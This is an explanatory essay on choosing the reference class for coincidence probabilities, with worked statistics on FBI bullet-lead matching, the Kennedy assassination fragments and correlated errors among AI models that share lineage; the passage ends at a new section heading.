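# Choosing the comparison group for chance agreement: bullets from one box and failures of related AI models

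## How agreement becomes evidence, and how bullets and AI models come to share an origin

Chance agreement is agreement between two things that does not come from the link someone is testing for. Suppose a lead fragment from a shooting has the same composition as the cartridges in a suspect's drawer. The fragment may have come from that drawer, or the suspect and the shooter may be strangers who bought similar ammunition. Or suppose two AI models give the same wrong answer to an exam question. They may derive from the same earlier model, or the question may have one wrong answer so plausible that most models would choose it. In both cases, how surprising the agreement is depends on how often it would occur without the link. That frequency depends on which other bullets or models one imagines in place of the one being tested.

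This imagined group is called the reference class, or comparison group. The coincidence probability is the probability that an item from this group would match even though the proposed link is absent. Two lead samples match if their measured compositions differ by no more than a stated allowance for measurement error. Any bullet belongs to many classes at once (its brand, its calibre, the stock of one shop), and the coincidence probability can change from one class to the next. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

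### The strength of a match

The usual measure of how much a match proves is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. In 2003 the FBI, which compared bullet lead for police forces across the United States, asked an outside scientific committee to examine the practice. The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004), illustrates the ratio with an example. It assumes that two bullets from the same melt (one pot of molten lead) match with probability 0.90, and that two bullets from different melts match with probability 0.002, by coincidence or laboratory error. The ratio is 0.90/0.002 = 450, so a match is 450 times as probable if the bullets share a melt as it is if they don't. The committee could not supply real values. The FBI had tried to estimate the coincidence rate from its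 case files, but the committee doubted the sample.

A likelihood ratio does not give the probability that the link exists. It changes whatever odds the other evidence had already set:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The same chemical match can be strong or weak evidence depending on the reference class. Suppose one cartridge in 1,000 across the country has a certain composition, but one in 5 has it in a town where the manufacturer shipped much of that lead. A bullet from a shooting there has this composition, as do all the cartridges of a man who lives in the town, so a match was certain if the bullet was his. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/1,000, or 1,000, using the national class, but only 5 using the local class. If the other evidence had put the odds that the bullet was his at 1 to 10, the national figure raises them to 100 to 1, and the local figure only to 1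 to 2. The local figure is the one to use if the shooter probably bought ammunition in town.

The shipment to one town is a possibility that Finkelstein and Levin (2005), in *Compositional Analysis of Bullet Lead as Forensic Evidence*, raise themselves. They also separate two inferences that are easy to run together. Shipping patterns have no effect on the likelihood ratio for "these bullets came from the same melt", because they do not change how often bullets from different melts match. They matter for the further step, "this bullet came from the defendant". If false matches between melts are rare, and the laboratory tests all of the defendant's bullets, the ratio for that second step is roughly

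1 / P(same melt | the bullet came from someone else)

This is the reciprocal of the chance that an innocent person would own a bullet from the same melt as the crime bullet. Manufacturers gave the committee no data on where they shipped their ammunition, so nobody could estimate that chance.

Experts have offered probabilities anyway. In a Texas case, State v. Earhart, an FBI examiner put the likelihood that two .22 bullets came from the same batch at about 0.000025 percent, or 1 in 4 million, using all the .22 bullets made in a year as the reference class. He later acknowledged that he had ignored the different types of .22 ammunition. The National Research Council judged this kind of calculation inappropriate without information on distribution.

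Two events are statistically independent when the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Only then can we multiply their probabilities to get the probability that both occur. Suppose three AI models each get one question in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same question about once in 1,000. If they are copies of one model under different names, all three will miss it once in 10. Real models fall somewhere between. One way to measure where they fall is both-wrong agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer on the questions they both get wrong. Interpreting that share requires a baseline, the amount of agreement expected under a stated assumption of no special link. With four answer options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong ones will agree a third of the time. In *Correlated Errors in Large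 Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found an average of about 60 percent on one public leaderboard.

### From the smelter's pot to the box

Most American bullet lead starts as old car batteries. A recycling smelter melts the scrap in a large pot, removes some of the impurities, and adds antimony to harden the metal. Bullet makers specify a range for antimony (0.85 percent, give or take 0.15, for one maker's .22 long rifle bullets) but only a maximum for most other elements. The amounts below those maximums differ from pot to pot, which made comparison possible. The FBI measured seven elements: antimony, arsenic, bismuth, cadmium, copper, silver and tin.

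The smelter pours the lead into blocks of various sizes. Some are billets, cylinders that go straight to the bullet factory's wire press. Others are ingots, which the factory may melt again, sometimes several of different composition together. The press forces a billet through a narrow hole to form wire, and a cutter chops the wire into slugs, which drop into a bin. Presses then shape the slugs into bullets, which usually go into another bin. Machines seat the bullets in cases with primer and powder, and the finished cartridges go into boxes, sometimes after a further wait in a bin. The National Research Council gives these approximate quantities, on the assumption that no lead goes to waste:

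| Unit of lead | Weight in pounds | .22 bullets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large melt pot | 200,000 | 35,000,000 |
| Smaller melt pot | 100,000 | 17,500,000 |
| Sow (a large block) | 2,000 | 350,000 |
| Billet | 70–350 | 12,250–61,250 |
| Ingot | 60–125 | 10,500–21,875 |

The largest pot would fill 700,000 boxes of fifty cartridges if its bullets stayed together, but they do not, mostly because of mixing in the bins. Several wire presses may feed one slug bin, and if workers start a new run before the bin is empty, the leftover slugs mix with the new ones. Bullets and loaded cartridges can get mixed the same way. Chemists who have analysed whole boxes routinely find more than one composition per box, and have found as many as 14.

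The melt is not perfectly uniform either. Some plants top up the pot while they pour, and in one set of measurements the tin content fell from 0.030 to 0.012 percent within half an hour. The committee therefore preferred the term "compositionally indistinguishable volume of lead", which might be a single billet or an entire pot and makes anywhere from 12,000 to 35 million bullets. American factories make some 9 billion bullets a year. Even 12,000 is far more than one customer buys, so several people should be expected to own ammunition of the same composition, as the National Research Council notes in its guidance for lawyers.

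A lot is a set of cartridges that the manufacturer assembled or packed as one production batch, and a box is a retail package from a lot. The number on the box may record the packing date or, at some plants, the date and shift of loading. In a Minnesota case, the code on two boxes pointed to the second shift at Winchester's plant in East Alton, Illinois, on February 9, 1982. Such a code does not show when the lead was poured, because packing follows a separate schedule.

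One melt runs through many lots, and one box can contain bullets from several melts. Two bullets from the same box may therefore fail to match, while two from different shops may match perfectly. "The same batch" can mean the same melt, the same uniform part of a melt, the same loading shift or the same packing date, and each meaning implies a different reference class. In the published dispute over the lead fragments from the Kennedy assassination, one side calculated the chance of a coincidental match among all ammunition of the brand, and the other argued for using bullets from the same box.

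Experts often blurred these meanings in court. In United States v. Davis, an expert told the jury that matching bullets must have come from the same box, or from another box that the same company made on the same day. There may have been hundreds or thousands of such boxes. The National Research Council found that the data could not be used to tie a bullet to a particular box and called any reference to boxes "seriously misleading". The FBI stopped using bullet lead comparison in 2005.

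### How AI models become related

AI models come to behave alike by several routes. The most direct is sharing weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Training a base model from scratch is expensive, so many developers take the weights of an existing one and train it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if its developer took another model's weights and trained them further, merged them with other weights, or quantized them (stored them at lower precision). It does not count a model as derived just because it uses the same architecture, the general layout into which the weights fit.

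Repeated fine-tuning produces a family tree of models. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), the root of the tree is a base model, every other model has exactly one parent, and siblings share a parent. For judging coincidences, it is more useful to count models as siblings if they descend from the same base model or teacher, however many steps back. A model's lineage is its whole ancestry, including the base model, any teacher models and its own earlier versions. This ancestry is no longer a simple tree when a developer merges the weights of two models, because the resulting model has two parents. A factory similarly combines sources when it melts ingots from different pots together.

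In distillation, a developer trains one model, usually a weaker one, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without needing access to the teacher's weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes distillation as legitimate and widely used, and says leading laboratories routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It also accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places the accusation within a years-long debate about where fraud ends and industry practice begins. The coincidence probability is the same whether or not the practice is lawful. A student model may pick up its teacher's mistakes even though a comparison of the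 two sets of weights might show no kinship.

Developers who don't use each other's models still draw on the same material. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, suggests three possible reasons why those errors resemble one another. The companies all train on large parts of the public internet. They all adjust their models using human ratings of answers, which may push the models toward similar habits. And their models are all transformers, the dominant design for language models. The first reason seems the hardest to avoid, because developers have only one public internet to train on.

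Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions on which developers compare models, also connect models. Developers trying to raise their scores on the same benchmark may shape their models in similar ways, and test questions can leak into training data. An error in a benchmark's answer key can also produce agreement unrelated to the models' origins, because two models that both give the true answer will appear to have made the same mistake.

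These routes overlap, as melts and lots do, and developers often don't document them publicly. Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026). The site has a field for naming the base model, but developers may leave it blank, and nobody verifies what they enter. The same paper cites a count by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60 percent of the models had no documented parentage. Commercial models are harder to trace. Kim and colleagues could look up the base architecture of the open models in their study, but could not consistently do so for the proprietary ones.

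In March 2026 Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, but only after users had spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final product, though that share is a poor guide to how much of the base model's behaviour survives. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor again took Kimi's weights, trained them further on a large body of code, and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed. Moonshot is also one of the three laboratories that Anthropic accused of distilling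 Claude, or training their own models on its outputs. If some of those outputs helped to train K2.5, then Composer was indirectly trained on Claude as well, and a programmer who asks Claude to check Composer's work is not getting a fully independent opinion.

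## The Kennedy bullet dispute: the same box, or every lot of the brand

President John F. Kennedy died of a gunshot wound to the head in Dallas on November 22, 1963. Governor John Connally of Texas, who was in the same car, survived wounds to his chest, wrist and thigh. The Warren Commission, the first official inquiry, concluded that Lee Harvey Oswald had fired three shots from a Mannlicher-Carcano rifle. It said that one shot missed, one hit both men, and one killed Kennedy. It identified the bullet that hit both men as a nearly whole one found on a hospital stretcher.

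Bullet lead matters because this account has only two bullets hitting anyone in the car. If a third bullet also hit someone, and Oswald missed with one of his three shots, somebody else must have been shooting.

In 1977 the chemist Vincent Guinn used neutron activation analysis to measure five lead specimens for the House Select Committee on Assassinations, which had reopened the case. In this method, a reactor bombards a sample with neutrons, making some of its atoms radioactive. The gamma rays from those atoms show which elements are present and how much of each. *Chemical and Forensic Analysis of JFK Assassination Bullet Lots* (Spiegelman, Tobin and colleagues, 2007) reprints his antimony results in parts per million (ppm). CE stands for Commission exhibit, and most of the ± figures cover only the randomness of radioactive decay.

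| Specimen | Where it came from | Antimony, ppm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CE 399 | Nearly whole bullet, hospital stretcher | 833 ± 9 |
| CE 842 | Fragment from Connally's wrist | 797 ± 7 |
| CE 567 | Fragment from the front seat of the car | 602 ± 4 |
| CE 843 | Fragment from Kennedy's head | 621 ± 4 |
| CE 840 | Fragments from the rear floor of the car | 642 ± 6 |

Guinn put the stretcher bullet and the wrist fragment in one group and the other three specimens in a second. He testified in 1978 that the five specimens came from two bullets and that he saw no evidence of a third.

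Guinn said that pieces of a single Mannlicher-Carcano bullet have nearly the same composition, while different bullets usually don't, even if they come from the same box of 20. With most other brands, he could not tell one bullet in a box from another. The Mannlicher-Carcano bullets had soft lead cores, to which the maker added no antimony for hardness, so the only antimony in them was what the refiners had left in. One bullet might have 20 ppm of antimony and the next from the same box 1,200. Guinn called the link between the stretcher bullet and the wrist highly probable, but declined to give a figure because he lacked the background data to calculate one.

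The argument depends almost entirely on antimony. Guinn's silver values, between about 8 and 10 ppm, barely separate the groups. *Proper Assessment of the JFK Assassination Bullet Lead Evidence* (Randich and Grant, 2006) also lists his copper values, which were 58 ppm in the stretcher bullet and 994 ppm in the wrist fragment, though he thought the two belonged together. He excluded copper because he believed that bits of the bullets' copper-alloy jackets had contaminated some samples. He may have been right, but a coincidental match is much more likely on one element than on the seven that the FBI later used.

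### Fourteen bullets from four lots

Kenneth Rahn and Larry Sturdivan, who defend Guinn's conclusion, later calculated the figure he had declined to give. In *The key problem of the tight groupings*, they suppose that the wrist fragment came from a different bullet of the same brand as the stretcher bullet, and work out how often two such bullets would agree as closely as these did. Their reference class is all the ammunition that the Western Cartridge Company made for the Mannlicher-Carcano. The company produced it in 1954 in four lots, numbered 6000 to 6003, reportedly of a million cartridges each.

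The data were Guinn's measurements of 14 bullets, two from lot 6000 and four from each of the others. Antimony ran from 24 to 1,218 ppm, with a median of about 250 and a mean of about 407. Since a few high values had pulled up the mean, Sturdivan, who did the main calculation, took the natural logarithm of each value. The logarithms came reasonably close to a bell curve with a mean of 5.567 and a standard deviation of 1.074. (A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a lognormal distribution.) Any concentration C then converts into a distance from the mean, in standard deviations:

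x = (ln C − 5.567) / 1.074

The wrist fragment, at 797 ppm, has x = 1.037, and on the bell curve 85.01 percent of bullets fall below that. The stretcher bullet, at 833 ppm, has x = 1.078, and 85.95 percent fall below that. A bullet with less antimony than the wrist fragment could agree with it just as closely, so Sturdivan extended the interval downward by the same distance, to x = 0.996, or about 763 ppm, and 84.03 percent of bullets fall below that. The coincidence probability is the share of the brand between 763 and 833 ppm, which is 85.95 − 84.03 = 1.92 percent, or about one bullet in 50.

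The same steps give a 1.8 percent probability that the head and floor fragments agree by chance. Sturdivan reports about 3 percent for the front-seat fragment agreeing with those two by chance, but the correct figure is 2.6 percent. He subtracted the fragment's x (0.7758) instead of the share of bullets below it (0.7811). His range of 2 to 3 percent should be roughly 1.8 to 2.6 percent.

Fourteen values are too few to show which curve is right. When Spiegelman and colleagues tried other distributions on the same data, several fitted as well as the lognormal or better. The exponential had a goodness-of-fit p-value of 0.71, against 0.54 for the lognormal (higher is better). *List of links to frequency distributions*, a page on Rahn's own website, suggests that the 14 bullets may be a mixture of two populations, one mostly of newly mined lead and the other of diluted scrap. Spiegelman and colleagues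 called the 2 to 3 percent questionable on these grounds. The criticism is fair, but an exponential curve with the same mean of 407 ppm still puts 2.5 percent of bullets as close to the wrist fragment as the stretcher bullet is. Rahn also made a simpler calculation, with the bullets spread evenly from 0 to 1,200 ppm, which gives 6 percent. The choice of curve might therefore triple the figure, but the choice of population can change it far more.

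Sturdivan treats four lots as one population on the basis of a test for differences between them. The test gave a p-value of 0.669, meaning that if the lots were alike, differences at least as large as those observed would turn up about two times in three. He concluded that antimony levels were consistent across lots. But with only 14 bullets, the test would probably miss even large differences, such as a lot with a sixth of the usual antimony or nearly twice as much. In his printed output, the third lot's typical antimony is 54 percent of the overall level, and the standard error beside it implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 186 percent.

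The test also compares only the average level of each lot. Lots with the same average can still have clumps of similar bullets within each box, and 14 bullets from four lots give only 19 same-lot pairs in which to detect them. The 2 percent figure comes mainly from the fitted curve, since the 14 bullets give little direct evidence about it. Even if none of them had fallen in Sturdivan's interval, the true share of the brand there could be as high as 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

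Rahn got far more extreme numbers by considering all the specimens together. Five specimens can be sorted into groups in 52 ways, and only one of these puts the wrist fragment with the stretcher bullet and the other three together, so he took 1/52 as the probability of the right grouping arising by chance. He then multiplied this by the chance that each small fragment would lie as close as it did to the right large one. If all three small specimens were strays, the result is about 2.5 in a million. But there is no reason to think the 52 groupings are equally likely, and the calculation counts the same fact twice, because a fragment that lies close to the right bullet is already in the right group.

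Rahn used these figures to derive a 99.7 percent chance that all the fragments are what they seem to be. That doesn't follow, because the chance that a matching fragment is a stray also depends on the prior odds. He adds that all these probabilities are moot, since no physical evidence of a stray exists. That is a better argument, and it concerns the prior odds.

### Thirty bullets from three boxes

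Spiegelman and colleagues bought one full box of the ammunition from lot 6000, another from lot 6003, and a half box that was probably also from lot 6003. They took ten bullets from each and measured them in much the same way as Guinn had. Many bullets from the same box matched in both antimony and silver, contrary to Guinn's testimony that virtually every bullet was distinguishable. A 1991 study by Peele and colleagues had already found many matches within boxes from other large American makers.

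Rahn (2007), in *Review of "Chemical and forensic analysis of JFK assassination bullet lots"*, read the clusters off that paper's plots. In the box from lot 6000, six of the ten bullets had around 50 ppm of antimony. In the half box, eight of ten had around 150 ppm. In the other box from lot 6003, five of ten fell into two smaller groups, near 1,000 and 1,700 ppm. Ten bullets make 45 pairs, so by this count at least 33 percent of the pairs in the first box agree closely, 62 percent in the second and 9 percent in the third. All three figures are well above 2 or 3 percent, and they vary widely between boxes.

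One of the 30 bullets, bullet 1 from lot 6003, matched CE 567, a specimen from the assassination, when each measurement was allowed four standard errors either way. Guinn's own second group requires that allowance, because CE 567 (602 ± 4 ppm) and CE 840 (642 ± 6 ppm) belong together only if 602 is raised by 16 and 642 is lowered by 24, which brings both to 618. Bullet 1 measured 576 ± 3.5 ppm, close enough to CE 567 to match by the same rule. With an allowance of two standard errors, it matches only after a correction of 2 to 5 percent for bias in the new measurements.

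The disagreement over the reference class is about one remark by Spiegelman and colleagues, that bullets from the same box were "a more relevant population for consideration". They gave no reason, but they showed with an example how much depends on the choice of class.

Suppose a box contains ten bullets, six of one composition and four of another, roughly the split found in lot 6000. Suppose also that there is no measurement error and that composition doesn't vary within a bullet. The evidence to explain is that the specimens fall into two groups by composition.

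- If the shooting involved two bullets from this box, there are 45 possible pairs. In 6 × 4 = 24 of them the bullets have different compositions, so the probability of the evidence is 24/45 = 0.53.
- If it involved three bullets, there are 120 possible sets of three. In 20 of them all three bullets come from the group of six, and in 4 all three come from the group of four. The other 96 contain both compositions, so the probability is 96/120 = 0.80.

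The likelihood ratio for two bullets over three is 0.53/0.80, or about 0.67. So the two-group pattern, which Guinn took as evidence of exactly two bullets, would slightly favour three. Spiegelman and colleagues called his testimony "fundamentally flawed" unless one has a very strong prior belief in two bullets. That overstates their result, because a ratio of 0.67 is weak evidence, and prior odds of 3 to 2 in favour of two bullets would cancel it.

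The same calculation can use an invented population in which any two bullets match only 3 percent of the time, close to Sturdivan's figure for the whole brand. Two bullets would then show two compositions 97 percent of the time. Three bullets would show exactly two compositions only if one of the three possible pairs matched, and the probability of that is just under 3 × 0.03 = 0.09. The ratio is now about 11 in favour of two bullets. Only the population has changed, not the specimens or the measurements. If the population has many equally common compositions, the ratio is roughly 1 divided by three times the match rate, so the evidence stops favouring two bullets once a third of all pairs match.

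Both versions ignore which specimens matched. The stretcher bullet is nearly whole, so the front-seat fragment came from a different bullet. If a third bullet left the fragment in Connally's wrist, it would have to match the stretcher bullet and differ from the front-seat fragment to produce Guinn's result. In the six-and-four box, three bullets can show two compositions in three equally likely ways, depending on which two agree, and only one of these gives Guinn's result. The probability of the evidence under three bullets therefore drops from 0.80 to 0.27, and the ratio becomes 0.53/0.27 = 2, now in favour of two bullets. With the invented 3 percent population, the ratio rises from 11 to about 33. Rahn was trying to account for this with his 1 in 52, and he was right that it belongs in the calculation. Even with the same-box population, the example slightly supports the two-bullet account,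 provided that pieces of one bullet are alike.

### Replies from Rahn and Fiorentino

Rahn's first objection was to the choice of population. He wrote that using bullets from the same box amounts to assuming that both shooters took their ammunition from one box, which seemed to him "unrealistically restrictive". Nobody knows even which lots Oswald's cartridges came from, so Rahn used all four.

The objection holds for a second gunman with his own supply. His bullets would be no more likely than any others of the brand to resemble Oswald's, so the high match rates within a box would not apply to him. Spiegelman and colleagues allow that a second shooter's bullets might have come from a different box. Pooling the lots is also reasonable for such a gunman, even if the lots differ, as long as his lot was unrelated to Oswald's. If the two men had bought from the same shipment, the pooled figure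 would be too low to the extent that lots differ, and the test with the p-value of 0.669 is too weak to rule out such differences.

The objection fails if the third bullet came from Oswald's own rifle, because the same box is then the natural comparison group. But a third bullet from that rifle would not point to a second gunman. In *NAA & JFK*, a letter to the journal that had published the paper, Fiorentino (2008) disputes the paper's claim that three or more bullets would make a second assassin likely. He argues that Oswald apparently fired three shots, and if all three had hit, there would be lead from three bullets but only one shooter. He considers this very unlikely given the other evidence, and Spiegelman and colleagues state that they rely on accounts in which one shot missed. Still, the same-box population suits a three-bullet account in which Oswald acted alone, and it would suit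 an account with two gunmen only if they shared a box.

A second gunman might also have used another brand, in which case even four lots are too narrow a comparison group. Sturdivan argued that a chance match would then be ten to a hundred times rarer, because most bullets contain much more antimony. But Spiegelman and colleagues found that about 14 percent of the bullets in one FBI collection from murder cases had antimony at or below the level of the assassination specimens. Low-antimony bullets are therefore fairly common, but to estimate the chance of a match, one would still need to know how many bullets fall within a few dozen ppm of the wrist fragment.

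Rahn's second reply is that the clusters lie near 50, 150, 1,000 and 1,700 ppm, while the Kennedy specimens have between 600 and 850. Only one of the 30 bullets fell in or near that range. The reply is strong because the relevant coincidence is a match to these particular fragments, and a box full of bullets at 150 ppm doesn't make that more likely. But it isn't conclusive. If Oswald's cartridges came from a box with a cluster near 800 ppm, another bullet from that box could easily match the stretcher bullet. Three boxes from two lots are too few to show how common such boxes are, and one isolated bullet is little evidence that bullets with mid-range concentrations never cluster.

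He also pointed out that one match in 30 is about 3 percent, as he and Sturdivan had predicted. (The paper's abstract says that one of ten test bullets matched, but the text makes clear that there were 30.) This agreement is weak evidence for their prediction. With one match in 30, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1 to 17 percent, and it should be wider still because bullets from the same box are not independent. The two figures also measure different things, since Sturdivan's is the chance of matching one chosen target as closely as another specimen did, whereas the new bullets could have matched any of five specimens, under a different allowance.

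Finally, Rahn argued that the 30 bullets were unrepresentative. Guinn had found large differences in antimony within some bullets, but Spiegelman and colleagues found almost none in the four they examined closely. Rahn reasoned that bullets that vary greatly from one to the next must come from poorly mixed lead, so some of them should also vary internally. He proposed that the maker had not fully mixed the virgin and scrap lead, leaving pockets of fairly uniform composition, and that the 30 bullets happened to come from such pockets.

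This explanation is plausible, but it supports part of what his opponents say. If pockets survive in the lead, neighbouring bullets will often be alike, and some boxes will be full of near duplicates. That contradicts Guinn's claim that he could tell bullets from the same box apart, and it's a reason to expect more matches within a box than across the brand. Rahn also calls the 30 bullets too unrepresentative to support the high match rate within boxes, yet he takes their one match as confirmation of his 3 percent. He also notes that overall they follow the same lognormal curve as Guinn's.

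Fiorentino's other objection was to the use of Bayes' theorem, the rule that multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio. The posterior odds in the paper compare two bullets with three or more, so the prior odds should compare the same things. The paper instead describes them as the odds of one shooter against several, and it never gives a value. He is right on both counts. Suppose the other evidence made two bullets nine times as likely as three. A ratio of 0.67 would lower the odds to 6 to 1, which still clearly favours two bullets. (His further complaint, that it makes no sense to speak of the probability of evidence, is mistaken, since a likelihood ratio consists of exactly such probabilities.)

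The same objection applies to the other side. Rahn concluded in his review that the fragments fit two and only two bullets "to a probability of at least 97%", and that the chance of a second shooter is 3 percent or less. He got the 97 percent by subtracting the chance of a coincidental match from 100 percent, without using prior odds.

### How much the pieces of one bullet differ

The calculations so far assume that two pieces of the same bullet would agree. Randich and Grant questioned this a year before the new measurements appeared. As molten lead solidifies, it forms crystals, or grains, and antimony collects at their boundaries. In sections of bullets from the same brand, Randich and Grant found grains from under 0.1 to over 1 millimetre across. A 50-milligram cube of lead has sides of about 1.6 millimetres, and Guinn's smallest samples weighed around 5 milligrams, so a sample might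 contain only one to three grains. Depending on how much boundary material the sample included, its antimony could be off by 100 to 200 ppm, about as much as the difference between Guinn's two groups.

Randich and Grant drew a second argument from Guinn's own data. Guinn had taken a small drilling from each of three test bullets, divided it into four parts and measured each part. The parts from one bullet measured 358, 983, 869 and 882 ppm. Averaging over the three bullets, Randich and Grant put the uncertainty from this unevenness at 13 percent, while the errors Guinn had reported were about 1 percent or less. With the larger figure, the group averages become 814 ± 75 and 626 ± 41 ppm. The error bars then meet at 1.6 standard errors, compared with more than 4 in Guinn's treatment. Randich and Grant concluded that the lead could have come from any number of bullets from two to five. It could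 not all have come from one, because the stretcher bullet is nearly whole.

In *Review Of The Statistical Part Of The RG Article* (2006), Rahn answered that unevenness inside a bullet is not measurement error, and that overlapping error bars are the wrong test. He argued that the test should be whether the averages of the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Using his critics' figures, he got a p-value of 0.014 and concluded that the groups were still distinct.

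Rahn is right about the test, but he misapplied it. The 75 and 41 are already the uncertainties of averages, and his calculation treats them as the spread of single measurements, which shrinks them a second time. The difference is 188 ppm and its standard error is √(75² + 41²), or about 85, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. Even that overstates the evidence, because Guinn formed the groups after seeing the values, and any set of numbers will look distinct once sorted into high and low. Unevenness within a bullet is indeed different from measurement error, but it matters just as much here. Two fragments of one bullet can differ by that amount, so the allowance for a match has to include it, and a wider allowance admits more coincidental matches.

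Rahn has better evidence against the grain theory. If grains were responsible, smaller samples should vary more. *Failed Prediction About Variability Vs. Size Of Fragments*, another page on his site, lists a variation of 90 percent between the 14 test bullets, 24 percent within the three that Guinn divided, 5 percent between the FBI's repeated measurements of the assassination lead, and 3 percent within the two assassination groups. The 3 percent figure shows little on its own, because it measures variation within one bullet only if each group is one bullet, which is the point in dispute. The FBI figure doesn't depend on that assumption. The close agreement within the four bullets that Spiegelman and colleagues examined is also evidence against a grain effect of 100 or 200 ppm in every bullet.

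Randich and Grant go too far in saying that nothing in the lead makes three, four or five bullets more or less likely than two. They showed that the lead fits all of these numbers, but hypotheses that all fit the evidence can still give it quite different probabilities. In *Comments from Arthur Snyder on my Essay #5*, the physicist Arthur Snyder estimated how often the wrist fragment would match the bullet it came from and how often it would match a different one. He set the allowance for a match at 150 ppm, wide enough to cover most of the variation that Guinn had found inside bullets. Two samples from one bullet would then match about 64 percent of the time. For different bullets, he compared the wrist fragment with 20 of Guinn's measurements on other bullets of the brand, none of which was in Dallas, and found four matches, or one in five. He put the likelihood ratio at roughly 4 to 1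 for the stretcher bullet, though his own figures give closer to 3.

Those 20 measurements came from only five bullets, so the one-in-five figure is very rough. Sturdivan's lognormal curve puts about 8 percent of the brand within 150 ppm of the wrist fragment, which would raise the ratio to nearly 8. Another approach is to apply Sturdivan's narrow interval to both hypotheses. The stretcher bullet and the wrist fragment differ by 36 ppm. Guinn's three divided bullets provide 18 pairs of samples from the same bullet, and only 3 pairs, or 17 percent, agree that closely. Dividing 17 percent by Sturdivan's 1.9 percent gives a ratio of about 9. The ratio would be over 50 if pieces of one bullet always agreed that closely. The true ratio may be somewhat higher than 9, because the measurements on these small samples had errors of 39 to 93 ppm, which would make some pairs appear to differ more than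 they do.

Sturdivan believed that the assassination fragments should agree better than Guinn's test samples did, because he thought the fragments came from neighbouring lead and the test samples from widely separated places in the bullet. But according to Randich and Grant, each set of four test samples came from a single drilling. If so, lead from one small spot can also vary widely.

With the whole brand as the reference class, these estimates favour the stretcher bullet as the source of the wrist fragment by a factor of about three to nine. This supports the two-bullet account, but much less strongly than Guinn suggested when he called a coincidence "extremely unlikely". If the rival bullet came from the same box, and that box was like the one from lot 6000, the factor is at most about two.

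## Deciding which population the question calls for

The choice between the brand-wide and same-box figures for the Kennedy lead depends on the rival explanation. If the wrist fragment didn't come from the stretcher bullet, who fired the bullet it did come from, and where did that person get it? The right comparison group is the stock the matching item would have come from if the rival explanation were true, and it has to be identified before match rates are considered.

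This is why the box suits a third bullet from Oswald's own rifle, while an unconnected gunman calls for at least the whole brand. Either choice assumes something about the rival bullet's history. Using the box assumes a very close connection to Oswald's bullet, and using the brand assumes the connection was no closer than for any other bullet of that make. Neither choice is right by default, though the box may look safer because it is more specific, and the brand because it seems to assume less.

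The strength of DNA evidence can depend greatly on who else might be the source. According to DNA-VIEW's *Realistic matching odds*, the odds against a chance match on a typical American profile are about 10¹⁴ to 1 if the true source is unrelated to the suspect. For the same laboratory result, they fall to perhaps 10⁶ to 1 if the suspect can argue that his brother might be the source.

*Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1996 report on DNA evidence, treats "someone else" as a random member of the population of possible suspects. It notes that experts don't always agree on whether this population should include everyone or only young men, or whether it should be local or national. The circumstances of the crime can often narrow the population by limiting who could have been there.

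### When the rival item may share a batch

Often a rival explanation leaves the source partly open. A second gunman might have bought his cartridges in another state, or from the same shelf as Oswald. Let w be the probability, if the rival explanation is true, that the matching item came from the same batch. A batch can be any set of things that resemble each other because of a common origin, such as bullets from one box or sibling AI models. Then

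coincidence probability = w × (rate within the batch) + (1 − w) × (rate in the population)

The two rates are the probability that an item from the batch would match and the probability that an item from the wider population would match. For illustration, suppose they are 0.40 and 0.03. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratios, assuming that two pieces of one bullet always match. If they match only half the time, the ratios are half as large.

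| w | Coincidence probability | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.030 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 2.5 |

Even a small chance of a shared batch, w = 0.1, raises the coincidence probability to 0.067, more than double the brand-wide rate. The shared batch contributes 0.040 of that. The batch and brand-wide terms are equal when w is about 0.07. Above that, most coincidental matches come from the shared batch, even if the rival item probably came from somewhere else.

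Finkelstein and Levin use the same decomposition for bullets, with the melt as the batch. They drop the second term because they take matches between different melts to be rare, which leaves the short form given earlier, 1/w in this notation. Dropping the term is reasonable for a seven-element comparison, but it would be a serious mistake for the Kennedy lead, where the comparison effectively rests on antimony alone. With w = 0, the short form makes a match conclusive, even though 3 percent of unrelated bullets would match anyway.

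The value of w has to come from evidence other than the match, such as where each person bought ammunition and how many boxes the shop had in stock. The likelihood ratio already accounts for the match, so using the match to set w would count it twice.

The formula can also average over rival explanations, but the result is misleading for some questions. Suppose that Oswald's bullets all came from one box and that, if the wrist fragment didn't come from the stretcher bullet, the odds are 4 to 1 that Oswald fired it rather than an unconnected gunman. The coincidence probability is then 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.326. This is the right figure for deciding whether the fragment came from the stretcher bullet. It is the wrong one for deciding whether there was a second gunman, because most of it comes from an explanation in which Oswald acted alone. For the unconnected gunman, the figure is still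 0.03. The match also raises the odds that Oswald rather than the gunman fired the other bullet from 4 to 1 to about 53 to 1, since a bullet from Oswald's box is about 13 times as likely to match as one from the gunman.

### Any match, or a match to this composition

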